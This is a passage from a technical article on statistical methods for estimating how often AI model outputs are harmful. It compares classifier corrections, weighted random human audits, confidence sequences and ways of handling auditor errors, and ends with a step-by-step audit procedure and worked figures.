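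In experiments with exam questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below two, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They acknowledge that the limit assumes uniform sampling and that other sampling methods might do somewhat better. When harm is rare, such methods can do much better, as the last row of this table shows. The table gives the number of human labels needed for a standard error of 0.02 points, ignoring error in the flag rate.

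| Method | Human labels |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen correction | 315,000 |
| Random sample, classifier's label as the guess | 250,000 |
| Random sample, no classifier | 25,000 |
| Random sample, best possible guess | 23,000 |
| Reading rates that depend on the flag | 4,200 |

A classifier for rare harm is therefore more useful for choosing what people should read than for labeling responses. The last figure is optimistic, though. With 4,200 readings, people would find no harmful unflagged responses 72% of the time, and the developer could then rule out only that the classifier had missed about 920 or more.

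The fourth row uses a version of prediction-powered inference that multiplies the classifier's label by a tuned weight. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that when labels are yes-or-no and the audit is completely random, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.083, almost exactly the classifier's precision. The paper also proves that even untuned prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the classifier is perfect.

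Its test on real data compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models in Chatbot Arena, using 41 to 49 human votes for each pair. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the untuned one, and 76 to 96 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. However, the lowest prevalence in the paper's simulations was 10%, and the classifier's labels are far more useful at that level than at 0.1%.

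Tuning can also make the estimate worse when there are very few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels, n. For bell-shaped data, the threshold is 1/√(n − 2). This formula doesn't suit the running example, whose labels are almost all zero. The example's correlation of 0.27 would pass the threshold with 16 labels, but 16 labels would usually include no harmful output.

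### Random audits when the other methods fail

The strongest argument for random audits is that they stay accurate when the classifier's errors change with the content. On Ameur and colleagues' benchmark with four agents, estimates from random audits were off by 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 17 points for the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their average bias was below 0.3 points for every agent, and their 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

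In the simulation with 48 groups of transcripts, randomly auditing 12% of the transcripts gave an average error of 1.8 to 2.0 points, while the correction by group gave 7.7 points at best. This comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels, because the paper doesn't report how many transcripts the 12% came from.

Random audits also did better than three judges without human labels. As the judges' errors became more dependent on each other, the average error of the three-judge estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the average error of a 10% audit stayed between 0.6 and 1.0. All of these tests were at least partly simulated. They show that a random audit removes the classifier's errors, but they don't show that it removes the auditors' errors, because they treated the experts' labels as correct.

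### Checking the estimate as labels arrive

Developers will want to check the estimate every day and stop auditing once it seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single look at a time fixed in advance. Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 episodes, and the intervals contained the true value at every look in only 54% of 200 runs. A *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals designed to be valid at all times simultaneously, did so in 99.5% of the runs.

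It works like a betting game. Take a candidate prevalence θ. For each new output, compute

W = g + (R / φ) × (h − g) − θ

If θ is the true prevalence, W averages zero. For each candidate θ, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 unit and multiplies it by 1 + λW after every output, where λ sets the size of the bet. The game is fair at the true θ, so by Ville's inequality the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. The developer can therefore discard any θ for which the stake has reached 20 and keep the rest as the interval. Ameur and colleagues split the stake between bets that θ is too low and bets that it is too high, and average over several values of λ. The 1 in 20 limit applies to the whole audit, so the developer can check the interval at any time and stop for any reason. The reading rates can also change during the audit, as long as each depends only on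 earlier results and on what the developer knows about the output before reading it.

The minimum reading rate φ also limits the size of the bets. With φ at 1 in 100, a single harmful response found among the unflagged ones makes W almost 100, so λ must stay below 0.01 or the stake could turn negative. With such small bets, the stake grows slowly. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, ruling out a prevalence of 0.2% in the running example would take roughly half a million responses, even with the best λ.

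*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how to make such sequences more efficient by learning the guesses and the reading rates as labels arrive. On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100.

The guarantee also requires the true prevalence to stay the same, so it ends when the developer updates the model or the traffic changes. To learn whether an update reduced harm, the developer should start a new sequence with the update and compare it with the old one.

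### When the auditors are wrong too

If auditors read a random sample of outputs, the estimate is unbiased for the rate of harm they would report after reading every output, even if some of their labels are wrong. If an expert panel's ruling counts as the truth, the same weighting can be applied a second time. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026), ordinary readers label a random sample and experts rule on a random part of it, again with known probabilities.

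Suppose the readers in the running example miss 10% of harmful flagged responses and call 5% of the false flags harmful. Of the 1,089 flagged responses they read, they call 131 harmful, including 81 that are. The experts reread all 131, plus a random tenth of the other 958. They confirm the 81 and find about one more in the random sample, which counts as ten because they reread only a tenth of those responses. The estimate is therefore about 91, close to the true 90, and it requires no assumption about how the readers' mistakes are related.

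Experts must also check some outputs on which the readers agree, because readers can make the same mistake. Chew and Williams ran simulations in which about 43% of items were positive. When they treated two readers' combined label as correct, the 95% intervals contained the true prevalence in 82%, 57% or 43% of runs, depending on how hard the items were. When they also used experts' rulings on a random subset of items, the intervals contained it in 94% to 95% of runs. In the two easier settings, using the readers' labels along with the experts' rulings cut the typical error by 12% to 19% compared with using the rulings alone. If the experts' rulings are biased, the estimate will be too.

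If no ruling is reliable enough, the developer can have several people label the same outputs independently and fit the Dawid-Skene model to their labels. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) likewise combines several human labels per item when coders make random mistakes. Fitting the model works best on flagged outputs, because harm is far more common among them than in all traffic.

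Content that misleads every reader will still distort the fit. Suppose that a share d of false flags looks harmful to all readers, and that a share e of the harmful flagged outputs looks harmless to all of them. If the model puts a share L of the flagged outputs in its harmful group, the real precision is

(L − d) / (1 − e − d)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula again, applied to the whole group of readers. If d is 2% and e is zero, the model estimates precision at 10.1% when the true value is 8.3%, and flagged harm at 0.11% of traffic when the true value is 0.09%. A developer who can show only that d is at most 5% and e is at most 10% would report flagged harm as a range, from 0.06% to 0.12% of traffic.

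### A combined procedure

The developer needs the classifier's label for every output in the traffic, a written policy, a reading budget, at least three auditors who work separately, and some specialists who can use evidence beyond the text.

1. Before drawing anything, fix the unit, the period, the traffic covered and the person who settles arguable cases. List separately any traffic that nobody may read, such as that of zero-retention customers, because the estimate won't cover it.
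2. Divide the outputs into flagged ones, suspicious unflagged ones and the rest. Choose a reading rate for each group, with a floor for the last, and store each output's probability when the draw takes place. Chew and Williams warn that their correction can fail if reviewers chose cases by undocumented rules.
3. Have one auditor read every drawn output without seeing the classifier's label. Mix in outputs whose right label is already known.
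4. Have at least two more auditors read a random part of the flagged sample, say 500 outputs, and fit the Dawid-Skene model to all the readings of flagged outputs.
5. Among unflagged outputs, harm is too rare for that fit. Have specialists reread everything that the first auditor called harmful and a random share of what the auditor passed.
6. Weight the results, add up the groups, and calculate an interval for each group separately. Use a confidence sequence if anyone will act on the figures before the audit ends.
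7. Set limits on shared mistakes, d and e, using the specialists' findings and the outputs with known labels. The auditors' agreement with each other can't supply these limits.

Several checks can reveal errors in the sampling or the labels. The weighted number of flagged outputs in the sample should be close to the known total, and a clear mismatch would mean that the recorded probabilities are wrong. In the running example, 1,089 readings at a weight of 10 match the 10,890 flags. With a fourth auditor, a developer can also test how well the Dawid-Skene model fits. When Pinterest replaces the risk score that guides its sampling, it runs the old and new versions side by side and expects the same prevalence from both. Before its staff accept a sudden change, they also ask experts to review the outputs that affect the estimate most. They are especially suspicious of rises because false alarms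 push the estimate up, but a developer who re-examined only rises would bias the series downward over time.

The running example might give these results if 2% of the false flags mislead every auditor. Each sampling interval has 97.5% confidence and leaves out uncertainty in the Dawid-Skene fit.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,890 | 989,110 |
| Read | 1,089 | 9,891 |
| Harmful in the sample, after corrections | 110 | 1 |
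| Estimated share of all traffic | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| Interval from sampling | 0.09% to 0.13% | 0% to 0.06% |
| Assumed limits on shared mistakes | d up to 5%, e up to 10% | auditors recognise at least half of the harm |
| Range with both | 0.04% to 0.15% | 0% to 0.13% |

A developer should publish all these rows, along with the policy, the reading rates, the number of arguable cases and the evidence for the limits. Readers who doubt a limit can then replace it and recalculate the range. The estimated total is 0.12%, and the full range is 0.04% to 0.28%. Reading more flagged responses would hardly narrow the range, because about half of its width comes from harm that the classifier may have missed.
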